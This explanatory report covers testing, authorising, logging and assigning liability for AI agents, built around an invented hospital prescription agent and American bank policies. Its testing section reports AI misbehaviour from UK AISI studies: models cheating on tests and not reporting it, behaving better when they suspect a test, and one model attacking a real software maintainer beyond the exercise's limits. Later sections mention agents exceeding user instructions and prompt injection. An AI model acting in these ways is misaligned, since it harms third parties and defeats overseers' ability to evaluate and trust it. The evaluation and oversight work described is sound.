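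An agent may also pass a test in a way the testers didn't intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably report it when asked. In a badly designed hospital test, an agent that can edit records could enter a recent date for a missing blood test, and software that compares dates would then mark the renewal as acceptable. Giving the agent read-only access to test results would prevent this.

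Another problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. An agent that believes no real people are involved may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so the test overstates the danger. But if it realises that its own conduct is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use. Both possibilities complicated the results of a UK AISI inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%.

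This may be a huge improvement, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had improved or were behaving better because they suspected a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning made-up results. The researchers still recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence, since models have sometimes attacked real targets that they described as simulated.

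The hospital can reduce this problem by testing the agent on real requests, in the software it will use once deployed, while clinicians still make the decisions. The agent would then have few clues that it was being tested.

### Stated values and actual conduct

UK AISI's inquiry provides strong evidence against relying on what the agent says it would do. Asking the agent would be much faster, since the hospital could present a hundred policy questions and check the answers in an afternoon.

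The inquiry followed an incident in July 2026, when the institute gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

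Järviniemi and colleagues used simulated tools to recreate the moment before the attack. Agents on long tasks often continue from a summary of their earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

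With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions.

The model attacked less often, in 3 of 25 runs, when the researchers also added a section that directly told it not to attack. An instruction in the agent's main prompt might work better still, but the remaining attacks are another reason to keep the hospital's opioid ban in code.

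Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly because it more often suspected a test. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three of the seven models.

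All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, in which a model works for a long time on a difficult problem and an attack may look like the only way to finish. Renewing a prescription is a much shorter task with less reason to break the rules, so the attack rates can't be used to estimate how often a renewal agent would misbehave. But the hospital can't assume that an agent will act on a fact just because it can state it. If the agent answers that it would never renew a drug without a kidney test, the hospital should still test it on cases where the patient hasn't had one, including some where the patient pleads for the drug, and count how often it renews the drug.

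### A staged launch

The hospital can gather evidence in stages, starting where mistakes can't hurt anyone. QA Financial's *Testing autonomy* describes similar advice for banks, which is to release an agent first to a small group of users, restrict what it can do, and set alerts that bring in a person. For the renewal agent, the stages might be:

1. **Prepared cases on a copy of the hospital's systems.** These include ordinary renewals, overdue tests, contradictory records and patients who try to talk the agent round. Staff must verify that the copy can't reach a real pharmacy. Anthropic found four incidents in which a faulty set-up had connected its models to the open internet during tests, although the models had been told they had no access.
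2. **Real requests, with no power to act.** The agent makes proposals, the checks run as usual, and clinicians decide without seeing either. Staff then compare the results. This takes as much clinical time as having no agent, but it supplies the 3,000 representative cases.
3. **A few low-risk drugs, with approval.** The agent handles 50 renewals a day, and a clinician approves each one. At this rate, another 3,000 cases would take 60 days.
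4. **Those drugs without prior approval.** Clinicians still review a sample each afternoon, and the hospital adds other drugs one group at a time.

The hospital should decide in advance what result would move the agent forward or back, because managers who have already paid for the agent will otherwise be tempted to explain away a bad result. A rule for moving back is especially useful in the fourth stage. The coded checks at the invented hospital block about 7 proposals a day. If that rate is steady and violations are independent, 15 or more blocks in a day would happen by chance only about twice a year. If something doubled the agent's violation rate, the hospital would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one such day within five days. After such a day, it could return to prior approval while staff looked for the cause.

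### What the tests should cover, and when to repeat them

Testing each component separately can miss violations that arise from a series of permitted steps. Suppose hospital policy lets the agent give a seven-day supply to a patient whose blood test is overdue. If the patient asks every week and the agent agrees each time, each supply is within the rule, but after three months the patient has had a full renewal without a test. A test that examined one request at a time would find nothing wrong. Deloitte's *Validating Agentic AI* recommends assessing the whole system as well as its individual agents and tools. The hospital should therefore include test patients who return several times, and check the entire sequence of actions.

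Because results for one version may not hold for the next, ISACA's *From Sample-Based Testing to Continuous Assurance*, from a professional association for IT auditors, advises organisations to track changes of model version and run regression tests periodically. A regression test repeats earlier cases to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. For the hospital, a reasonable schedule might be:

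| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version, in the agent or in a check | All 3,000 cases, then a period without power to act |
| Same model from a different hosting company | A fixed set of several hundred cases, run repeatedly |
| Edited instructions | The fixed set, plus new cases about whatever the edit was meant to fix |
| New tool or wider permissions | Whole sequences that could involve the new tool, including misuse |
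| New drug, rule or limit | Cases just inside and just outside the new limit |
| New language, patient group or telephone line | A new representative sample from that group or channel |

An agent's performance can vary with the company hosting its model, even when the model is supposedly the same. For this reason, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page compares the same models at different hosts, with the tasks, policy and grading held constant.

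Repeating the 3,000 cases doesn't have to take another 150 hours of clinicians' time. The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same requests and have clinicians read only the cases where the two propose different actions. If the versions differ on 3%, that is 90 cases, or four and a half hours. This comparison won't find mistakes that both versions make, but the original test should already have given the hospital an estimate of those.

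A supplier may also update its model without notice, and Deloitte warns that an agent's behaviour can drift too gradually for ordinary monitoring to detect. The hospital can ask for advance notice of updates in its contract, and can run the same hundred test cases every night to check for unannounced ones. A hundred cases are too few to detect a small rise in rare violations, but they would probably reveal an update that made the agent ignore the drug list.

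## Verifying who authorised an agent and recording what it did

An agent that passes every test can still follow instructions from the wrong person or go beyond what its user asked for. Before accepting an agent's request, an organisation needs to know the agent's authority, meaning which actions someone has permitted it to take and on whose behalf. Afterwards, the organisation needs a record of the agent's actions that can settle a dispute. In October 2026, American banks found this hard to do with agents from outside their own organisations.

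### Outside agents in bank accounts

The trouble came mostly from shared passwords. Some bank customers gave an agent their username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. Users of Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September and that can advise them on their finances, have another option. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that they can connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data to apps with the customer's consent.

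Mills (2026) reported on 22 October, in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, that banks had difficulty telling an agent that logs in this way from the customer, and that many couldn't tell whether the customer had asked for what the agent was doing.

Several banks had already begun to keep outside agents out. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors, "You don't want rogue agents." Its finance chief said the bank blocked some of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, described similar limits at two more banks, and Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, named five in all. The public evidence is better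 for some of them than for others:

| Bank | Restriction on outside agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that use customers' login details | The bank's statements |
| Bank of America | Limits access to consumer deposits; wants a person to approve money leaving an account | The bank's statements |
| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions | The bank's statements |
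| Morgan Stanley | Began blocking agents | Unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | Restricted or blocked agents | Press reports without details |

More alarmingly, Mills's sources said that some agents had contacted call centres or attempted things their users did not seem to have requested. But the sources were unnamed, the report describes no particular transaction, and Reuters could not immediately verify the claim. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements are hard to evaluate, because a bank that can't tell agents from people could miss a rogue agent, and a bank that doesn't know what a customer asked for can't be sure that an agent went beyond it.

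Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, which warned that agents could move households' idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average American current account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. JPMorgan is meanwhile building its own service for moving spare cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The security concern is real, since an agent with a password can do nearly everything the customer can, but banks may be slow to admit agents even after it is resolved.

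For now, most large banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which budgeting apps such as Quicken already have. Since August, customers of Scalable Capital, a German bank, have been able to place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok if they approve each trade, but the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Some smaller American banks are also giving agents access to accounts, as Yang reported in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

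### How a delegated credential works

A password shows only that whoever entered it knows it. It doesn't identify the agent or limit what the agent can do, and the customer can withdraw it only by changing it everywhere. A delegated credential, or signed permission, would work roughly like this:

1. **The customer proves their identity.** They might use a passkey on their phone or a government-issued digital ID.
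2. **The agent gets an identity of its own.** Its provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.
3. **The customer signs a permission.** For example, "The agent with this public key may pay City Electric from my current account, up to $200 a month, until 31 March 2027." If anyone alters the text, the customer's signature no longer matches it.
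4. **The agent presents the permission with each request.** It also signs the request with its own key, so a thief who copies the permission can't use it without that key.
5. **The bank checks the request.** Its software verifies both signatures, then compares the account, payee, amount and date with the permission. It also adds up what the agent has already spent.
6. **The customer or the bank can revoke the permission.** The bank then refuses further requests, while the customer's own login keeps working.

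Suppose the agent asks to pay City Electric $140 on 5 January, and the bank pays. If the agent asks to pay another $80 on 20 January, the bank refuses because the month's total would be $220. It also refuses a $50 payment to any other company, whatever reason the agent gives. Revoking the permission on 21 January would stop the February payment but wouldn't recover the $140.

The invented hospital could need two kinds of credential. The medical director could sign one that lets the hospital's own agent renew listed drugs. Patients could sign the other kind for their personal AI assistants. Without it, an assistant may log in to the hospital's website with the patient's password, as agents did at the banks. A woman who manages her father's medicines would need to prove both her own identity and his permission.

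Proving identity is the hardest step in some countries, though Sweden and Norway have BankID and Singapore has Singpass. Daly reports that EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, although the European Commission doubts that all of them will. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, and WE BUILD, a European digital wallet project, see these wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. The United States leaves the matter to its states, a few of which offer digital driving licences. Proving identity is less of a problem for a bank, which has already checked its customers' identities, than for an online shop that has never dealt with the buyer.

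### Standards and what is in use

A permission is useful only if the organisation receiving it can read and verify it, so agents, banks and shops need common formats. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work on these in April. One group, chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working out how users can let an agent sign in without giving it a password. The other, chaired by people from Visa and Mastercard, covers payments and is starting from two designs, Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the group will evaluate and develop both further, so the final standard could differ from either.

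Payment companies are also working on the problem outside FIDO. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explained that it would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer had authorised the agent to do, information they don't routinely share today. Visa, Mastercard and the payments firm Ant International launched a "Know-Your-Agent" initiative in September to identify and verify agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Each company would keep its own risk controls. Meta is developing another protocol, Poppy, with Sierra.

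There may never be a single format. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to become the standard. Banks may therefore have to support several protocols, or accept only agents that use the ones they choose.

Existing products are narrower. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reported that Ant International introduced a business account in September from which agents can move money under set permissions. Mastercard and Alchemy, a blockchain company, planned to launch an agent payment option the same month, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026). Ant can enforce permissions on its own accounts without waiting for anyone else. As of December 2026, though, customers still can't expect every agent to be able to present a signed permission to every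 bank, and the shared standards appear to be unfinished.

### What a credential can't show

A valid credential doesn't show that the agent understood its user. Suppose a customer lets an agent move up to $2,000 a month into a savings account and tells it to "put away whatever I don't need". The agent moves $1,800 that the customer needed for rent. The signatures and payee are correct and the amount is within the limit, so the bank has no reason to refuse.

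The credential also doesn't show why the agent made a request. If a malicious web page tricks a shopping agent into buying the wrong item, the agent signs that order with the same key as any other. A customer may also sign a permission without reading it, or because a fraudster on the phone tells them to. The credential can still limit the damage, for example by capping spending at $200 a month and allowing payments to only one approved payee.

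However, tighter limits make the agent less useful. A permission for one item at one price from one shop leaves little room for error, but the customer has to sign a new one for every purchase. People who sign many of these may stop reading them, as Anthropic's testers did with requests to run commands. A permission to spend $150 a week on groceries avoids the repeated signing, but the agent can still make many poor purchases within that limit.

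Authority from one person may not be enough either. A patient can authorise an assistant to request a renewal but can't authorise it to overrule the hospital's limit on how old a blood test can be, so the hospital still needs to run its own checks after verifying the credential.

A credential system also doesn't stop agents that bypass it. Customers can still give an agent their password, or sign in and then let it control the browser. Banks will therefore have to keep looking for agents posing as customers, although customers would have less reason to use such agents if the credential system let them do what they wanted.

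### What an audit log must hold

When a customer disputes a payment, the bank may have a record of what the agent spent but not of what the customer asked for (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). The agent's provider may have the record of the customer's request. If both companies record the credential's number, an investigator can match the request to the payment.

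The hospital controls more of the process, so it can keep most of the evidence in one audit log. One entry for a renewal of lisinopril, the blood pressure drug, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 20417, step 8; 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Who asked | Patient 7731, signed in with a passkey |
| Who authorised the agent | Medical director's permission no. 6: listed drugs, up to 90 days' supply, expires 31 March 2027 |
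| Data used | Current dose 10 mg; kidney test 14 May 2026; blood pressure reading 2 September 2026 |
| Proposed action and tool | Renew for 90 days through the pharmacy system |
| Versions | Model 4.2; instructions 18; rules 31 |
| Checks | Drug listed: pass. Dose: pass. Kidney test 203 days old, limit 365: pass. Blood pressure reading within six months: pass |
| Human review | None required |
| Result | Pharmacy accepted the order at 10:42:09 |
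| Fingerprint of the previous entry | 9f3c…a71e |

An auditor could use this entry to repeat the date calculation, or to find every renewal that used rules version 31 if that version turned out to have a mistake. The entry copies the values the agent used because someone may later correct the patient's record. If the log only linked to the record, a renewal based on a wrong test date could look inexplicable after the correction.

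The log should also include refusals, blocked proposals and failed attempts. If it left out blocked proposals, the hospital couldn't notice that its coded checks had blocked 15 of them in a day instead of the usual 7.

Auditors can use the case number to follow the full path of an agent's actions, including unexpected ones. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA told Daly that auditors must test this path as well as the individual steps. If each renewal takes eight steps, 1,000 requests a day produce nearly 3 million entries a year. Nobody will read them all, so the hospital needs software that can search them by patient, drug, version and outcome.

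The agent shouldn't write this log itself. UK AISI found that models didn't reliably report their own cheating, and even an honest model can leave something out. Every proposal already passes through the checking software on its way to the pharmacy, so that software can record what the agent proposed and what happened next.

### Detecting tampering

Someone at the hospital might want to change an entry after a patient comes to harm. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from its contents and the fingerprint before it:

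*fingerprint of entry n = H(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)*

If an administrator changes the kidney test date in entry 500, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. If the administrator updates the copy, entry 501's own fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain. To detect this, the hospital can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour. A rewritten chain wouldn't match the auditor's copies, so the administrator could only hide changes to entries made since the hospital last sent a fingerprint. The auditor learns nothing about patients from the fingerprints.

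The chain can't reveal that an entry was false from the start, or that the software never recorded an event. Comparing the log with someone else's records can help detect both problems. If the pharmacy received 701 renewals on a day when the log shows 700, either the log is missing one or the agent has another route to the pharmacy.

### Why written reasons aren't proof

Some firms in Merzlova's study couldn't reconstruct a system's decisions. A good log would let them retrace the data, checks and actions, but it wouldn't show what inside the model produced the proposal. Many agents also write out reasons, but these may not accurately describe what produced the proposal.

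A model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may describe what influenced the decision or only what a good explanation would usually say. The picnic-planning agent that Watson and colleagues tested justified its plan with rule sets that didn't exist. A made-up reason can be harder to spot when the fact it cites is true. If an agent refuses a renewal and writes "blood test too old", and the test is old, the reason looks right even if the agent would have refused with a recent test.

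The hospital can test such a reason by changing the fact and rerunning the case. Because a model's answers vary, it might run the case 20 times with the old test date and 20 times with a recent one. If the agent refuses 19 times with the old date and twice with the recent one, the date clearly mattered. If it still refuses 18 times with the recent date, the decision probably had another cause. Rerunning the case requires the exact inputs and the same model version, which the provider may have retired by the time a patient complains.

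The written reasons are still worth keeping because they can suggest what to test. If a clinician read them before approving the proposal, they also show what the clinician was told.

### Full logging and privacy

A log of everything an agent read would duplicate the hospital's medical records and open them to auditors and engineers who don't treat the patients. Privacy law limits this, but investigators need detail. Suppose the agent read a note that the patient "gave up on the tablets in March" and renewed the drug anyway. If the log recorded only "read clinical notes", it would not show the mistake.

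The hospital can divide the material between a main log and a separate encrypted store. The main log would hold the case number, versions, check results and final outcome. The encrypted store would hold the patient's identity, the test values and the exact passages the agent read. Staff would need a second person's approval to open a case there, and the system should log each opening.

Storing only a fingerprint of the sensitive material in the hash chain also helps with deletion. Removing an entry would break the chain, but the hospital can delete the material and leave the fingerprint. The software should add a long random number to the material before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise someone could work out a test date by fingerprinting all 365 dates in a year and looking for a match. The hospital would delete the random number along with the material.

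The hospital still has to decide how long to keep the sensitive part of the log. A patient may discover an injury long after the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. Deleting the sensitive part early protects the privacy of patients who never complain, but it leaves the few who do unable to show what the agent read.

Log entries that reveal an agent's errors will also show that a clinician approved a renewal after four seconds, and managers could use this to discipline staff instead of reducing their workload. Clinicians who expect to be disciplined may leave each case open for a minute without reading it, and the hospital would lose one of its few signs that reviewers are overworked.

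## Settling who pays when an agent causes harm

Suppose the invented hospital's agent renews a drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the patient ends up on dialysis. The audit log may show which test result the agent relied on, but that doesn't determine who pays for the injury. The agent can't pay, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The patient therefore bears the cost unless the law, a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to the hospital or the software company.

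### The routes to compensation

The patient has several possible claims, and each requires different proof:

| Route | What the patient must prove | Likely defendant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | The hospital, perhaps the software company | Courts have few examples of what reasonable care with an agent looks like |
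| Professional duty | A clinician fell below the standard of care | The clinician who approved the renewal, and the employer | Perhaps no clinician saw it |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the injury, often without proof of carelessness | The software company | American courts haven't settled whether software is a product |
| Contract | Someone broke a promise to the patient | Whoever made the promise | The patient has no contract with the software company |
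| Consumer protection | A business misled its customers or treated them unfairly | The business the customer dealt with | It suits lost money better than physical injury |

In negligence cases, American judges have sometimes compared the cost of a precaution with the average loss it would prevent. By that test, the hospital would have a weak defence for skipping $6 reviews that each prevent an average loss of $16, and a better one for skipping reviews that each prevent only $1.60. But no court is bound to decide this way, and jurors may dislike a hospital that has put a price on its patients' injuries.

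Software's status under product liability law may be changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not the ideas in its messages. A wrong dose looks more like a defect than an idea, so product liability might apply more easily to an agent that renews prescriptions, though other courts don't have to follow this ruling.

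### What agency law offers

The law has rules for when one person acts on another's behalf and something goes wrong. It calls the person giving instructions the principal and the person acting for them the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) examines how far these rules fit software that shops for its user.

A principal can't spell out everything, so a human agent also has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, you tell your agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight so that it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has been unreliable lately. If the agent spends $150 and this exceeds their authority, they owe you the extra $50.

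If a software agent overspends by $50, nobody automatically owes you that money. You either absorb the loss or find a legal reason why the software company should pay. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Nobody had told it to spend that much, but its user may not have forbidden it.

A human agent must also be loyal, acting for the principal's benefit and not their own. Suppose you ask an AI agent to buy an item for under $500, and it finds one seller charging $425 and another charging $450. It pays $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. You got what you asked for within budget, so you may never learn that you overpaid by $25. Riedl and Desai distinguish this from a mistake, because the agent may be working exactly as its provider intended. A hospital could face the same problem if its agent's provider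 had a deal with a drug company.

Agency law also protects the other side of the transaction. A seller may want to know who the principal is before agreeing to a deal. If a human agent conceals the principal, the agent can be personally bound by the contract, so the seller still has someone to pursue. A seller who deals with an anonymous software agent cannot pursue the agent in this way.

Riedl and Desai distinguish software from human agents because software can't consent to an agency relationship or face financial or even criminal penalties for abusing it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often consult, treats programs as tools of the people who use them. Riedl and Desai want developers to build loyalty and disclosure into how they align agents. That would probably prevent some losses, but someone would still have to pay for the rest.

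### What courts have decided

Few courts have ruled on these questions, and the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, involved a chatbot that only gave information. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow this. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

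The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that acts. California has since written a similar principle into law. As of January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

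*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the software provider's liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected each time. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday (the company, not its software) was the employers' agent, because they had handed over part of their hiring decisions to it. In May 2025 the court let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claims.

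The case was still before that court in early 2026, and neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If the agency theory survives, other companies that sell screening software could owe compensation to applicants they have no contract with, whatever the terms of their contracts with employers.

### The EU's new product liability law

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It expressly covers software, including AI, and holds the manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a safety update.

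The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

No contract can remove these rights, but they have limits. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a bank customer whose agent moved the rent money into a savings account couldn't claim under it. It also applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A hospital that uses the agent isn't normally its manufacturer, so a patient who blames the hospital's supervision needs a different claim, usually under national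 negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### How American banks moved losses to customers

In the United States, banks have tried to settle the question through their own terms. As well as restricting outside agents' access to accounts, several of them made customers responsible for any agent they let in. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, described most of the changes:

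| Bank | Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | A customer who lets in an outside AI accepts all risks and losses, even from unintended actions |
| Bank of America | 27 October | Warned customers not to give agents their login details |
| PNC | 18 November | Disclaims responsibility for agents that customers let in |
| Citi | The same week | The customer also bears losses if the agent leaks their login details or is hacked |
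| Citizens | The same week | Emailed customers a similar warning |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own |

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says the bank "may" treat a tool's requests as if they came from the customer. The agreement itself is stronger. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), it states that an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank doesn't screen these transactions, even when a malicious instruction hidden in a web page has manipulated the agent. The agreement defines agents broadly enough to include a scheduled bookkeeping script.

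Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until they notify the bank. A bank spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see this. That is a fair reason to require notice, but a weaker reason to make customers pay when an agent has ignored an order to stop, a case raised by Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer.

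Much of the liability for AI agents' actions rests on rules that predate them. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, including those they "did not want or intend". The bank has extended this rule to software, which can't be sued for the money as a person, such as a customer's adult son, can.

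Citi's terms go furthest, as 송 (2026) explained in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. If a login that a customer gave an agent reaches other people, Citi treats their actions as authorised by the customer too. Citi said it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials. The new terms do not apply to the bank's own agents.

Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, thinks AI developers should also be responsible when transactions go wrong, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). But a bank's terms bind only the bank and its customer, so the customer would still have to recover the money from the developer, whose own terms may disclaim responsibility.

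### Whether the banks' terms would hold

The terms apply only as far as the law allows, and the main law is Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the customer usually loses no more than $50 if they report it within two business days. But if the customer gave someone access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop allowing them. As 송 reported, the government's official interpretation applies this rule even when the person goes beyond what the customer allowed. Its examples are family members and colleagues, and it doesn't mention AI.

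The customer seems likely to lose under either legal reading when an agent makes an ordinary mistake. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the customer made the transfer. If it treats the company running the agent as someone the customer gave access to, the exception applies. The customer could argue that the rule assumes a person who can be held to account, but no court or regulator has decided this.

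Hacking is different, because the customer never gave the hacker access. Suppose a thief steals a customer's password from an agent's provider and takes $3,000, and the customer reports it the next day. If the transfer counts as unauthorised, the customer loses at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. Under Citi's clause, the customer loses all $3,000. The federal statute doesn't let a contract waive the rights it gives consumers, so this part of Citi's terms looks the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Business customers have less protection, since Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts.

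On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators had started to examine whether banks' terms unfairly hold customers liable for losses caused by AI agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining this question at major banks. The state hasn't found that any bank broke the law.

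California's examination may matter more than private lawsuits. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation over the limits of consumer protection law, but Wells Fargo's May agreement sent most disputes to binding arbitration and waived class actions. If other banks have similar clauses, arbitrators will decide many early disputes without setting precedents. A state regulator isn't a party to those agreements and can act without waiting for a customer to sue.

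Unsettled liability has also held back at least one bank. According to Albu, Bank of America told CNBC in October that it would keep its limits on agents while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments they authorise. This is better evidence than the surveys that liability blocks deployment, although the bank may also want the limits to protect its deposits.

### Contract caps

A hospital buying an agent is in a similar position to the bank customers. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to these contracts, warns that suppliers typically provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. They also usually exclude liability for lost profits and indirect losses, and cap their total liability at the fees the customer pays. A supplier may promise to cover claims that its software infringes someone's copyright, but it seldom promises to cover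 claims from people its agent has harmed.

Suppose that the hospital pays $300,000 a year for its agent, and that faulty renewals injure several patients, whose claims against the hospital come to $2 million. If the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most $300,000 and has to find the other $1.7 million. Insurance would reduce this. The table assumes a policy that pays up to $1 million after the hospital has paid the first $100,000 itself:

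| Arrangement | Provider pays | Insurer pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees, no insurance | $300,000 | $0 | $1,700,000 |
| Cap of one year's fees, with insurance | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| Cap of three years' fees, with insurance | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Contract excludes patients' claims, policy excludes AI | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |

The cap doesn't bind the patients, who never signed the contract and may sue the provider directly. It may also be unenforceable in some cases, because some countries forbid companies from limiting liability for injuries caused by their negligence.

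Paying a modest amount for a higher cap can be worthwhile. If the chance of such a loss is 2% a year, raising the cap from $300,000 to $900,000 saves an uninsured hospital $12,000 a year on average (0.02 × $600,000), or 4% of the fees. Clifford Chance thinks that customers who spend heavily can often get better terms, while buyers of off-the-shelf products may have to accept the terms offered. It advises customers with weak contracts to limit what the agent can do. The hospital could restrict the agent to drugs for which a mistake is unlikely to injure anyone.

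### Insurance

Older insurance policies often don't mention AI, so the hospital can't tell whether they cover an agent. For example, a malpractice policy may cover errors by the hospital's clinicians but might not cover an agent's error in a prescription renewal that no clinician saw.

Some insurers are now explicitly excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes generative AI from a business's general liability cover, including cover for bodily injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for professional liability and some other policies, that applies to almost any use of AI.

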